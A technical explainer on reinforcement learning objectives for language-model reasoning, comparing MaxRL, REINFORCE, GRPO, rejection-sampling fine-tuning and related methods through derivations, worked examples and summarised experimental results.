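Suppose a model answers a prompt 16 times and gets two answers right. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the two correct answers and divides by 16. If we instead discard the wrong answers and average over the rest, we divide by 2. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) shows that dividing by the number of correct answers moves the objective from the pass rate p towards log p. The resulting algorithm is called MaxRL.

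### Why cloning correct answers maximises log p

For one prompt s, the pass rate is the total probability of the correct answers. The log-derivative identity gives its gradient as a sum over those answers:

∇p = Σ_{a correct} π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s)

By the chain rule, ∇ log p = ∇p / p, so

∇ log p = Σ_{a correct} ( π(a|s)/p ) ∇ log π(a|s)

The ratio π(a|s)/p is the probability that the policy gives answer a, given that its answer is correct. The right-hand side is therefore the average of ∇ log π over the policy's correct answers, which is the gradient of filtered cloning.

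In the four-action example, it is (0.15, 0.45, −0.4, −0.2), the reward gradient divided by the pass rate of 0.4.

If filtered cloning draws fresh samples for every step, each step follows the gradient of the same function, log p. It then has the same objective as gradient ascent on log p, which is a much stronger link than equal gradients at one point.

MaxRL has to average over correct answers within each prompt. If a program instead pools the correct answers to all prompts and averages over the pool, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 supplies 50 times as many answers as one with a pass rate of 0.01. This weighting by p cancels the 1/p, so the expected direction is again that of REINFORCE. Two versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning can therefore have different objectives just because one keeps every correct answer and the other gives every prompt the same total weight.

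Davis and Recht describe how to follow log p exactly by sampling answers to a prompt until B of them are correct, then averaging the gradients of those B. This takes about B/p answers, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 needs about 100 answers for each correct one. They note that ordinary supervised learning could be done the same way, though wastefully, by sampling labels from the model until one matches the given label and only then updating.

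### What a fixed number of samples optimises

MaxRL instead draws a fixed number N of answers to each prompt. If K of them are correct, the update is the average of ∇ log π over those K, or zero if K = 0. Given at least one success, the correct answers are independent draws from the policy's correct answers, so the expected update is ∇ log p. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Overall, the expected update is therefore

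( 1 − (1 − p)^N ) ∇ log p = ( 1 − (1 − p)^N )/p × ∇p

To find the function that has this gradient, we can use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p. The factor in front of ∇p above is the sum of a geometric series:

( 1 − (1 − p)^N )/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(N−1)

Multiplied by ∇p, the k-th term of the series is (1/k) ∇pass@k. So the expected update is the gradient of

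pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@N/N

The logarithm has a matching expansion. For p between 0 and 1,

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

and since (1 − p)^k is 1 − pass@k, the gradient of log p is the sum of (1/k) ∇pass@k over all k. MaxRL with N samples optimises the first N terms of this infinite sum. The first term alone is the pass rate, which is why Tajwar and colleagues call ordinary reinforcement learning a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood.

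Drawing more samples makes the gradient estimate less noisy in both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but in MaxRL it also changes the objective. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01, the factor in front of ∇p is 1 with one sample, about 15 with 16 samples and about 72 with 128, and it approaches 100 as the number of samples grows.

To reduce the noise, the algorithm subtracts the average of ∇ log π over all N answers, which is zero in expectation. Up to a constant factor, the advantage of answer i is then

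A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (mean of the group)

GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead, so switching between the two means changing one line of code. If one answer in eight is correct, MaxRL gives the correct answer an advantage of +7 and each of the others −1, while GRPO gives about +2.65 and −0.38.

The published algorithm skips prompts with no correct answer, so it loses one term. If it kept these prompts, the subtracted average would push the policy away from the wrong answers it had just sampled. Averaged over all groups of N samples, that push equals (1 − p)^(N−1) ∇p, which is the N-th term. With 16 samples, the algorithm therefore optimises 15 terms, and with two samples it optimises only the pass rate.

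### From weights to objectives

Davis and Recht obtain the objectives of REINFORCE, rejection sampling and GRPO from a single formula. For M sampled answers to a prompt, the weight on each answer depends on whether it is correct and on how many of the other M − 1 answers are correct. If s of the others are correct, the weight is b_s for a correct answer and a_s for a wrong one.

Now hold the other answers fixed. Then s is a constant, and we can subtract a_s from both weights as a baseline without changing the expected gradient. This leaves a reward of b_s − a_s for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, so the expected contribution is (b_s − a_s) ∇p. The number s follows a binomial distribution, and averaging over it gives an expected update of h′(p) ∇p, where

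h′(p) = Σ_s (b_s − a_s) × C(M−1, s) p^s (1 − p)^(M−1−s)

Here s runs from 0 to M − 1, and C(M−1, s) is the number of ways to choose which s of the others are correct. By the chain rule, h′(p) ∇p is the gradient of h(p), so every such choice of weights amounts to maximising some function h of the pass rate.

For REINFORCE, b_s is 1 and a_s is 0, so h′ = 1 and h(p) = p. For filtered cloning that skips when no answer is correct, b_s is M/(s + 1), and the sum is (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p, the same factor as in MaxRL. For GRPO, h′(p) approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, as the group grows. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would make h close to the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

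The two papers write the objective of filtered cloning differently. Davis and Recht's version is

h_M(p) = log p + H_M + Σ_{k>M} (1 − p)^k / k

where H_M = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. Tajwar and colleagues write the first N terms of the series for log p, −Σ_{k≤N} (1 − p)^k / k. That is log p with the later terms removed, or log p + Σ_{k>N} (1 − p)^k / k. For M = N, the two expressions differ only by the constant H_N, so they have the same gradient.

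The formula also implies that no weighting of this type can optimise log p exactly with a fixed number of samples. Since h′ is a polynomial in p, it stays finite as p approaches zero, whereas the slope of log p grows without bound. Optimising log p exactly therefore requires sampling until an answer is correct.

### Two prompts, one hard and one medium

The table shows how much the choice of h matters. It gives the weight h′(p) that each method puts on ∇p for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 and for one with a pass rate of 0.5.

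| Method | Objective | Weight h′(p) | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10 | 2 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | Σ pass@k/k | (1 − (1 − p)^16)/p | 15 | 2 |
| Maximum likelihood | log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 |

The GRPO row overstates a little how much GRPO favours the hard prompt, because it assumes that the group is large enough to measure the standard deviation precisely. With 16 answers, the weight cannot exceed √15, or about 3.9, which is the advantage of a lone correct answer. The binomial formula gives weights of about 3.7 for the hard prompt and 1.9 for the other. With 16 samples each, GRPO therefore favours the hard prompt by a factor of about 2, and MaxRL by a factor of about 7.

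Equal weights still produce unequal updates, because ∇p is much smaller for the hard prompt. Suppose a single score controls each prompt's pass rate, as in a softmax over one right and one wrong answer. The derivative of the pass rate with respect to the score is then p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for the hard prompt and 0.25 for the medium one. Under REINFORCE, the update to the hard prompt's score is therefore about 25 times smaller. With the weights in the table, the updates for the hard and medium prompts are 0.10 and 0.50 under GRPO, 0.15 and 0.50 under MaxRL, and 0.99 and 0.50 under maximum likelihood, so only maximum likelihood gives the hard prompt the larger update.

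The methods also differ on easy prompts. At a pass rate of 0.99, GRPO's weight for large groups is 10 again, while MaxRL's is about 1. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this extra weight on easy prompts is partly why models trained with GRPO often lose variety in their answers.

### Image labels, where log p is computable

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on a task where one can maximise log p directly. They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier from scratch on ImageNet, treating the predicted label as an action that earns a reward of 1 if correct. Each image has one correct label, so log p is the log-likelihood that classifiers are usually trained to maximise.

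With about 1,024 or more sampled labels per image, MaxRL nearly matched ordinary supervised training. GRPO improved with more samples but stayed behind. REINFORCE hardly learned, and its pass rates were still below 0.003 after 1,500 steps.

The theorem predicts the match between MaxRL and supervised training. REINFORCE's failure is harder to interpret, because its steps may have been too short regardless of how it weighted the images. At the start, the network gives each correct label a probability of about 0.001, so the gradient of p points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of log p but is about 1,000 times shorter. Tajwar and colleagues tried learning rates up to 1.0, only ten times the value they settled on, which is far too small an increase to make up the difference. They also point out that starting from random weights may be to blame, and that REINFORCE does produce usable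 gradients on a pretrained model.

### Mazes and school maths

The next two experiments used tasks with many correct answers, where nobody can compute log p directly. In the first, a transformer with about 3 million parameters learned to find paths through 17 × 17 mazes. It trained briefly on example solutions and then by reinforcement learning on a million mazes, with 256 others kept for testing. The comparison included RLOO, a version of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other answers in the group, and which therefore maximises p. After 9,000 steps, RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16.

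In the second experiment, the 360-million-parameter language model SmolLM2 was trained for 50 passes over the GSM8K maths problems, with 128 answers per problem. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL was slower, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and kept improving.

The table gives test results in per cent for GSM8K and for a longer maze run with smaller batches. The entropy bonus is an extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied, and the PKPO method maximises pass@16 directly.

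| Method | Maze pass@1 | Maze pass@256 | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

MaxRL beat its rivals even on the measures they optimise. RLOO maximises pass@1 and got 27.5% on GSM8K, against 33.2% for MaxRL. PKPO maximises pass@16 and got 53.6% on that measure, against 60.3% for MaxRL. So MaxRL's lead can't come simply from having an objective closer to the test measure.

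A more likely explanation is that more prompts keep producing a gradient under MaxRL. When the model was trained on GSM8K with GRPO or RLOO, the training problems gradually split into those it always solved and those it never solved, and neither kind produces a gradient. With MaxRL, pass rates stayed spread over the whole range, and the model produced at least one correct answer to more of the problems throughout training.

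### Competition maths with Qwen3

In the largest runs, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 maths prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. They compared MaxRL with GRPO on four benchmarks, including AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the MaxRL model also had a higher pass@k than both the base model and the GRPO model, whereas GRPO often fell below the base model at large k. With a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answer, the GRPO models needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many samples as the MaxRL models to reach the same success rate.

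MaxRL optimises a sum of pass@k terms, so it naturally does well on pass@k, but that matters only if a verifier can identify the correct answer among many. Majority voting takes the most common answer and needs no verifier. The 4-billion-parameter MaxRL model also led under majority voting, though by a smaller margin. It scored 74.0% on MATH-500, against 72.4% for GRPO and 69.8% for the base model, and 14.0% on BeyondAIME, a harder set, against 7.0% for both of the others.

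Tajwar and colleagues also tested whether MaxRL had taught the model anything new. With 4,096 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, the base model and the GRPO model each solved 23 of the 30 at least once. The MaxRL model solved 27, including three that neither of the others solved. The researchers examined 15 correct responses to these three problems, and the other two models gave them a very low probability. This is some evidence that MaxRL taught the model something new, but AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so checking only the final answer will count some lucky guesses as correct over thousands of attempts.

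### Is log p the better objective?

Tajwar and colleagues argue for maximising log p by analogy with supervised learning, where people train classifiers to maximise the log-likelihood of the correct label rather than its plain probability. They argue that developers use the plain probability for reasoning tasks only because they cannot differentiate through the sampling of an answer. MaxRL removes this obstacle but requires more samples.

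Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the identity, h(p) = p, because every increasing h has the same optimum if the model is expressive enough. They add that log p is the likelihood of observed data only if the question has exactly one correct answer. If it has several, the problem is closer to classification where more than one label counts as right.

The analogy with classification fails in one respect. Log-likelihood is attractive partly because it rewards calibrated probabilities. If a label is right 70% of the time, the best prediction is 0.7. A deterministic verifier always accepts the same answers, so there is no such frequency to match, and the best pass rate is 1 for every increasing h.

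The argument from a shared optimum is weaker in practice, because training usually stops well short of the optimum. Suppose a small model can reach pass rates of either 0.9 and 0.1 on two prompts, or 0.45 on both. The first option scores higher under REINFORCE, since its average is 0.5 against 0.45, and also under GRPO's arcsine objective. The second scores higher under the logarithm, because averaging logarithms ranks the options by their geometric means, which are 0.3 and 0.45. The first option is better if each user gets one answer, but if a verifier can choose among 16 answers, the second is better because it succeeds almost always, compared with about 91% of the time for the first.

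Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, makes a related criticism in more detail. Zheng studies the weights p^(−γ), which give REINFORCE at γ = 0 and maximum likelihood at γ = 1, and warns that comparisons at a fixed learning rate can mistake a longer step for a better objective. The remedy is to compare steps of equal length. If the prompts' gradients do not interfere with one another, the improvement in a test measure v(p), summed over prompts, per unit of step length is approximately

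Σ v′(p) w(p) ℓ / √( Σ w(p)² ℓ )

where w(p) is the weight on a prompt and ℓ is the squared length of its ∇p. This is largest when w is proportional to v′. For pass@1, v′ is 1, so the best weights for the next small step are those of REINFORCE. With the two prompts above and one score for each, REINFORCE gains 0.25 in total pass rate per unit of step length and maximum likelihood only 0.12.

Maximum likelihood therefore makes less immediate progress in pass@1. If it still ends up ahead, the benefit must come from something this one-step calculation leaves out, such as hard prompts that become learnable later or learning that transfers between prompts. The GSM8K run, in which MaxRL started slowly and finished ahead, is consistent with this explanation.

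The formula also leaves out noise, which Zheng treats separately. MaxRL gives full weight to the average over a prompt's successful answers, whether there is one or sixteen. REINFORCE scales that average by K/N, so if only one of 16 answers succeeds, the average gets a weight of 1/16. MaxRL therefore relies most heavily on the prompts for which it has the least data. Weights with γ above 1 would make this worse. Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on the test measure, the model and the noise, and that γ = 1 has no special status.

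### Rewards between 0 and 1

The link to likelihood is clearest for 0/1 rewards, but MaxRL also runs on any nonnegative reward, in which case it maximises the logarithm of the average reward. Tajwar and colleagues tested this on mazes with a larger reward for shorter paths, and MaxRL beat GRPO on both the average reward and the best of 32 attempts.

Because MaxRL divides by the average reward, adding a constant to every reward changes how it weights prompts, much as it changes the weights in reward-weighted regression. If average rewards are 0.01 and 0.5 on two prompts, MaxRL with many samples weights them 50 to 1. After adding 1 to every reward, the averages are 1.01 and 1.5, and the ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by subtracting the lowest reward in each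 group before dividing.

### Other tests of the weighting

Jia and colleagues arrived at nearly the same algorithm from a different idea. They split a total reward of 1 equally among each prompt's correct answers, so each of K correct answers gets 1/K. Subtracting the mean reward then gives MaxRL's advantages divided by the group size, and the objective again has one fewer term than there are samples.

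They added this change to six existing methods and trained two models on maths problems with eight answers per prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the average over five benchmarks rose by 3.2 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on the method. With GRPO, it rose from 59.9% to 66.5%. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the gains were 2.9 to 5.8 points. Some of the benchmarks are small (a 10-point gain on AIME is three problems out of 30), but scores almost always rose.

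Jia and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that MaxRL works by preserving variety. Tajwar and colleagues found that MaxRL kept the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, higher than GRPO did. But when Jia and colleagues added their change in runs on Qwen3-8B, entropy mostly fell and accuracy still rose.

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied when extra weight on hard prompts helps. One of their methods, Linear-R, uses MaxRL's advantage but keeps the −1 for each wrong answer when the whole group is wrong. By the calculation above, it keeps the last of the N terms. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles, starting from a pass rate of about 0.025. Linear-R reached about 0.80, while GRPO and RLOO levelled off at about 0.74. Three runs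 of Linear-R gave similar results.

A weighting based on the log odds also stopped at about 0.74, although it gives hard prompts at least as much weight as Linear-R does. The log-odds weighting also gives easy prompts extra weight, so part of Linear-R's advantage may come from devoting less of each update to problems the model can already solve.

The advantage disappeared when Heckel and colleagues started from models that already reasoned fairly well. On two maths data sets with initial pass rates of 0.3 and 0.4, they found no notable difference between the weightings. This is roughly what we would expect, because between pass rates of 0.3 and 0.7 the weight 1/p only falls from 3.3 to 1.4, while GRPO's stays close to 2. The initial pass rates are averages, so the data sets may include a few very hard prompts, but most of the training signal in such a run comes from prompts that all the methods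 treat similarly.

Yang (2026) found something similar in *ANCORA* while training a model to write and solve its own program-verification problems. Yang divides by the mean for theoretical reasons, but saw no large or consistent difference from dividing by the standard deviation, as in GRPO, in early runs that were not a controlled comparison.

The best weighting may also change during training. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) sorted more than twenty weightings, including MaxRL's, by how they treat hard and easy prompts and how they balance correct and wrong answers. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems. Focusing on hard problems made each update more informative but noisier, because the signal came from few samples. This helped early in training, while focusing on problems of medium difficulty worked better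 later. Their method, FADE, adjusts the weights during training. On the smaller model, it reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting, and on the larger model, 2,000 steps earlier.

A further experiment suggests that the answers a run collects matter at least as much as how it weights them. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes training Qwen3-1.7B by maximum likelihood on the saved answers from an earlier reinforcement learning run, in the order the run produced them. This imitation recovered the original run's final performance, whether that run had used MaxRL, GRPO or RLOO. At large k, it exceeded the original pass@k on MATH-500 and recent AIME problems. The imitating model did not generate its own training data, but the data came from a policy that was improving along much the same path.

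## GRPO: whether it is filtered fine-tuning, and what wrong answers add

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards wrong answers, whereas GRPO gives them negative weights, which makes them less probable. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) still argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO, as applied to language models, reduces to repeated filtered fine-tuning. This is close to right for the average update on fresh samples. But wrong answers make a difference when groups are small or when training takes several steps on one batch, and both are usually true in practice.

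### Writing an answer as a single choice

Developers usually describe text generation as a task with many steps, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The environment only appends the token to the text, so it adds no randomness and no new information. The verifier scores only the finished answer, and GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage. Samineni and colleagues conclude that dividing the task into steps makes no real difference, and that the model in effect makes one choice, a whole answer, and receives one reward. Such a one-step problem is called a contextual bandit.

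This part of the argument is correct. Giving every token in an answer the same advantage A produces the gradient A ∇ log π(answer), which treats the whole answer as a single choice, as with the trajectories in the section on DAgger.

Samineni and colleagues are less convincing when they also treat equal credit across tokens as a shortcut that abandons reinforcement learning's concern with future rewards. If the only reward comes at the end, the total reward that follows any token is the final reward, so REINFORCE for multi-step tasks also gives every token the same weight. The resulting gradient estimate is noisy but correct on average. Even a one-step problem is a reinforcement learning problem, because the model has to find good answers by trying them.

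Dividing by length does change the gradient. The original GRPO divides each answer's gradient by its number of tokens, which on fresh samples has the same effect as dividing its advantage. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then has an effective advantage of −0.01 if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000, so long wrong answers are penalised less than short ones. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones.

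Samineni and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while correct answers grew only slightly. Wrong answers did not grow in this way when the model was trained on correct answers alone. Samineni and colleagues therefore doubt that longer answers are evidence that a model is learning to reason.

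### From GRPO to weighted fine-tuning

In the rest of the derivation, Samineni and colleagues simplify GRPO's objective by dropping the penalty for drifting from a reference model, as many developers also do, and assuming that PPO's clipping has no effect. That assumption is exactly true for the first step on a batch and nearly true afterwards. In *Rewards as Labels*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the probability ratios during GRPO training and found that clipping removed the gradient for only about 0.3% of tokens.

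All correct answers to a prompt now share one weight, u, and all wrong answers share another, −v. The update is the average over the group of

u ∇ log π for a correct answer, and −v ∇ log π for a wrong one.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out GRPO's weights for a pass rate p:

u = √((1 − p)/p) and v = √(p/(1 − p))

When a quarter of the answers to a prompt are correct (p = 0.25), each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Wrong answers are three times as common, so the positive and negative totals cancel. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) uses this balance to rewrite GRPO's objective for a prompt as √(p(1 − p)) times the gap between the average score of its correct answers and that of its wrong ones. An answer's score here is its clipped probability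 ratio.

In the last step, Samineni and colleagues replace both weights with 0.5 and call the result filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The name is misleading, because filtering normally means leaving out the wrong answers, and their version keeps them. The method is REINFORCE with a constant baseline of 0.5, except that it keeps PPO's ratio and clipping and skips groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

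### On average, lowering wrong answers raises correct ones

Whether such an update counts as imitation depends on what the wrong answers contribute. Let g_c be the average of ∇ log π over the policy's correct answers, and g_w the average over its wrong ones. Averaged over all the policy's answers, ∇ log π is zero, so

p g_c + (1 − p) g_w = 0

The two averages therefore point in opposite directions, and moving away from the wrong answers is the same as moving towards the correct ones. The expected update is

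u p g_c − v (1 − p) g_w = (u + v) p g_c = (u + v) ∇p

The expected update depends only on the sum of the weights, u + v. Setting v to zero gives filtered cloning and setting u to zero gives training on wrong answers only, but both follow ∇p. In the four-action example, lowering C and D with weight 1 gives the same expected update as raising A and B, namely (0.06, 0.18, −0.16, −0.08).

Centring the rewards moves weight between u and v without changing the sum, so it leaves the expected update alone. GRPO's weights add up to 1/√(p(1 − p)), the factor that gives it the arcsine objective from the section on MaxRL. Equal weights of 0.5 add up to 1, as in plain REINFORCE. GRPO and the version with equal weights therefore pull each prompt in the same direction but emphasise different prompts. (Division by length breaks this pattern, because it makes the reward depend on more than the verdict.)

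We can therefore call the *expected* update imitation of the model's own correct answers, even if the algorithm uses only wrong ones. A single wrong answer, however, gives the model something to avoid but nothing to copy, and the updates point towards correct answers only when averaged over many mistakes.

The number of wrong answers needed to estimate the gradient depends on the pass rate p. The average gradient over wrong answers is p/(1 − p) times as long as the average over correct ones. At a pass rate of 0.01 it is only 1/99 as long, but the gradient of a single wrong answer is as large as usual, so the average is hard to distinguish from noise. At a pass rate of 0.99, correct answers have this problem instead. GRPO gives more weight to whichever kind of answer is rarer, which is also the more informative kind.

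### The GSM8K and Countdown experiments

Samineni and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with five answers per prompt. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
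| Correct and wrong, equal weights | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |
| Correct only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Wrong only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |

On GSM8K, equal weights did about as well as GRPO, including on larger models. Qwen3-8B reached 91.5% with equal weights and 92.1% with GRPO, and DeepSeek-Math-7B reached 83.7% and 82.4%. But GSM8K may not be a demanding test of the difference. DeepSeek-Math-7B is a mathematics model, yet it scored 0.07% before this training, so part of what it learned was probably just to give answers in the required form.

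The methods differ more clearly on Countdown. The fairest comparison is with GRPO without the KL penalty, since the fine-tuning versions have no penalty either. Fine-tuning with equal weights scored nearly five points below it at both model sizes. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone did best on the small model but scored 17 points below GRPO without the penalty on the larger one.

The methods also gave different results on problems outside the training set. Samineni and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K and tested it on the harder MATH-500. GRPO lowered its score from 40.8% to 34.0%, while equal weights raised it to 49.4%. They describe the second score as "slightly higher", but it is 15 points above GRPO's. Their experiments show that exact weights often matter little on the training task, as the formula suggests when both versions follow ∇p on every prompt,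 but they do not show that the two methods produce the same model.

### What centring does in a small group

Suppose the policy in the four-action example gives the answers B, C, C and D. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, only B contributes to the update, which is a quarter of ∇ log π(B), or (−0.025, 0.175, −0.1, −0.05). This lowers the score of A only because the policy did not sample it.

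Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 gives B a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of −0.25. The weights now add up to zero, so the terms that lower every score in proportion to its probability cancel. The update is (0, 0.1875, −0.125, −0.0625), which leaves A's score unchanged. A step of size 1 now lowers A's probability by 0.3%, compared with 3.2% when the mean is not subtracted.

Averaged over all possible groups, the two updates have the same direction, because the probability of A rises sharply whenever A is sampled. But a language model has far more valid answers than any group can contain. If each update lowers the probability of every valid answer missing from its group, variety can disappear by chance. The wrong answers in a centred group help to prevent this.

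Centring leaves no gradient at all when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, because each reward then equals the group mean. For G answers, this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight answers per question and a pass rate of 0.1, there is a 43% chance that all eight are wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot help in that case, because the rewards are all the same. Generating these answers takes computing time, but the model learns nothing from them.

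### RAFT and the prompts with no correct answer

Learning nothing from a group of answers can be better than training on it. Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with RAFT, the version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that repeats the cycle with the latest model. RAFT++ adds PPO's ratio and clipping. Their REINFORCE uses rewards of +1 and −1 without a baseline, so it pushes down every answer in an all-wrong group. Reinforce-Rej is the same method but leaves out groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, in per cent.

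| Method | Treatment of wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Discards them | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Discards them | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Lowers all of them | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Lowers those in mixed groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | Lowers those in mixed groups | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models without training on any wrong answers. On the Llama model, even plain RAFT beat REINFORCE.

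Xiong and colleagues then changed one part of REINFORCE at a time on the Llama model. Removing groups with no correct answer gave the largest improvement. Removing groups with no wrong answer did little, and once both kinds of group were removed, dividing by the standard deviation gave almost no further improvement. They conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes from ignoring prompts on which every answer was wrong.

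Groups with only wrong answers are useful in principle. On very hard prompts they contribute about half of REINFORCE's expected gradient, because with equal weights wrong answers contribute as much to it as correct ones. Removing these groups must therefore help by improving stability or reducing noise. With four answers per prompt, an all-wrong group gives very little information about where the correct answers are.

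One result from Xiong and colleagues does not fit this explanation. They found that subtracting the group mean on its own did not improve the reward and moved the policy further from its starting point, even though it also gives every answer in these groups a weight of zero. Removing these groups and subtracting the mean differ only in how they weight mixed groups and perhaps in the size of the resulting steps, so one of these differences must also matter.

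Wrong answers had a clearer effect on the variety of the model's answers. RAFT++ led GRPO early on but improved more slowly after about 100 rounds, once its entropy was low. Xiong and colleagues attribute this slowdown to a lack of exploration.

As a test, they raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which let rare tokens become slightly more likely before their gradient stopped. A token with probability 0.01, for example, could rise to 0.0128 on one batch instead of 0.012. Entropy became more stable, and RAFT++ did better late in training. So part of RAFT++'s weakness was a lack of variety, which can also be preserved without using wrong answers.

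In other experiments, wrong answers appear to matter more. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to judge computer code, compared RAFT with a version of GRPO that was only partly on-policy. This version of GRPO did better at every model size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which the study attributes to its use of wrong answers. A later section covers a 2026 test that holds the prompts and the verifier fixed.

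### Several steps on one batch

The identity that makes wrong answers equivalent to correct ones holds only for samples from the current policy. Once the policy changes, the old batch no longer reflects how often the policy produces each answer, and negative weights become dangerous.

Suppose we keep maximising the weighted log-probability of one batch. A correct answer contributes a positive weight times log π, which can never exceed zero, but a wrong answer contributes −v log π, with v > 0, which grows without limit as π approaches zero. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that driving the probability of a single wrong answer to zero is enough to make the whole objective arbitrarily large.

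In the four-action example, GRPO's weights are about 1.22 for A and B and −0.82 for C and D. The weighted log-probability is −0.16 at the old policy. It rises to about 15.3 at a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, and D a probability of e^(−100), although the pass rate halves from 0.4 to 0.2. With fresh samples, D would have stopped appearing, so the updates would have stopped pushing its probability down.

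GRPO avoids this partly because it uses the ratio ρ = π/π_old instead of a logarithm. A wrong answer contributes −vρ, which cannot rise above zero, and its gradient shrinks as the answer becomes rarer. Clipping removes this gradient even sooner. With ε = 0.2, lowering C's probability from 0.4 brings no further gain once it reaches 0.32.

The drawback is that the policy soon stops learning from the batch. When Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K with increasingly outdated data, PPO stopped improving and REINFORCE without a ratio became much worse. Their own method, TOPR, kept improving on the same data. It uses ordinary weighted cloning for correct answers and multiplies the gradient for wrong ones by ρ, capped at 1.

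Clipping does not limit the push against a token in a wrong answer if the token has become more probable since sampling, so that push grows in proportion to ρ. Zhai and colleagues argue that such tokens can dominate an update. In their measurements, 0.34% of tokens in wrong answers had ρ above 1.2, and their average gradient weight was 1.36, compared with 1.00 for typical tokens. These tokens therefore carried about half a per cent of the total weight on wrong answers, so they could dominate only through a few extreme tokens in particular updates.

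Centring rewards also changes the expected update when the data come from an older policy. Meta's AsymRE, a variant of REINFORCE, subtracts slightly less than the mean reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this adds a term that trains the model to imitate everything the older policy wrote, right or wrong. Adding a constant to every reward in reward-weighted regression produces the same term. It slowed learning there, but it can help here by offsetting some of the push away from old mistakes. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) likens the effect to the caution built into methods for learning from fixed data, which is needed because those data provide little information about actions that rarely appear in them.

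### Learning from mistakes by maximum likelihood

The trouble with negative weights comes from the logarithm, not from the use of wrong answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a way to learn from wrong answers by ordinary maximum likelihood. They start from the fact that the old policy is a mixture of its correct and its wrong answers:

π_old(a|s) = p π₊(a|s) + (1 − p) π₋(a|s)

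Here π₊ is the old policy given that its answer is correct, and π₋ is the old policy given that it is wrong. The goal is to turn the model π into π₊. If π were already equal to π₊, the distribution of wrong answers would have to be

( π_old(a|s) − p π(a|s) ) / (1 − p)

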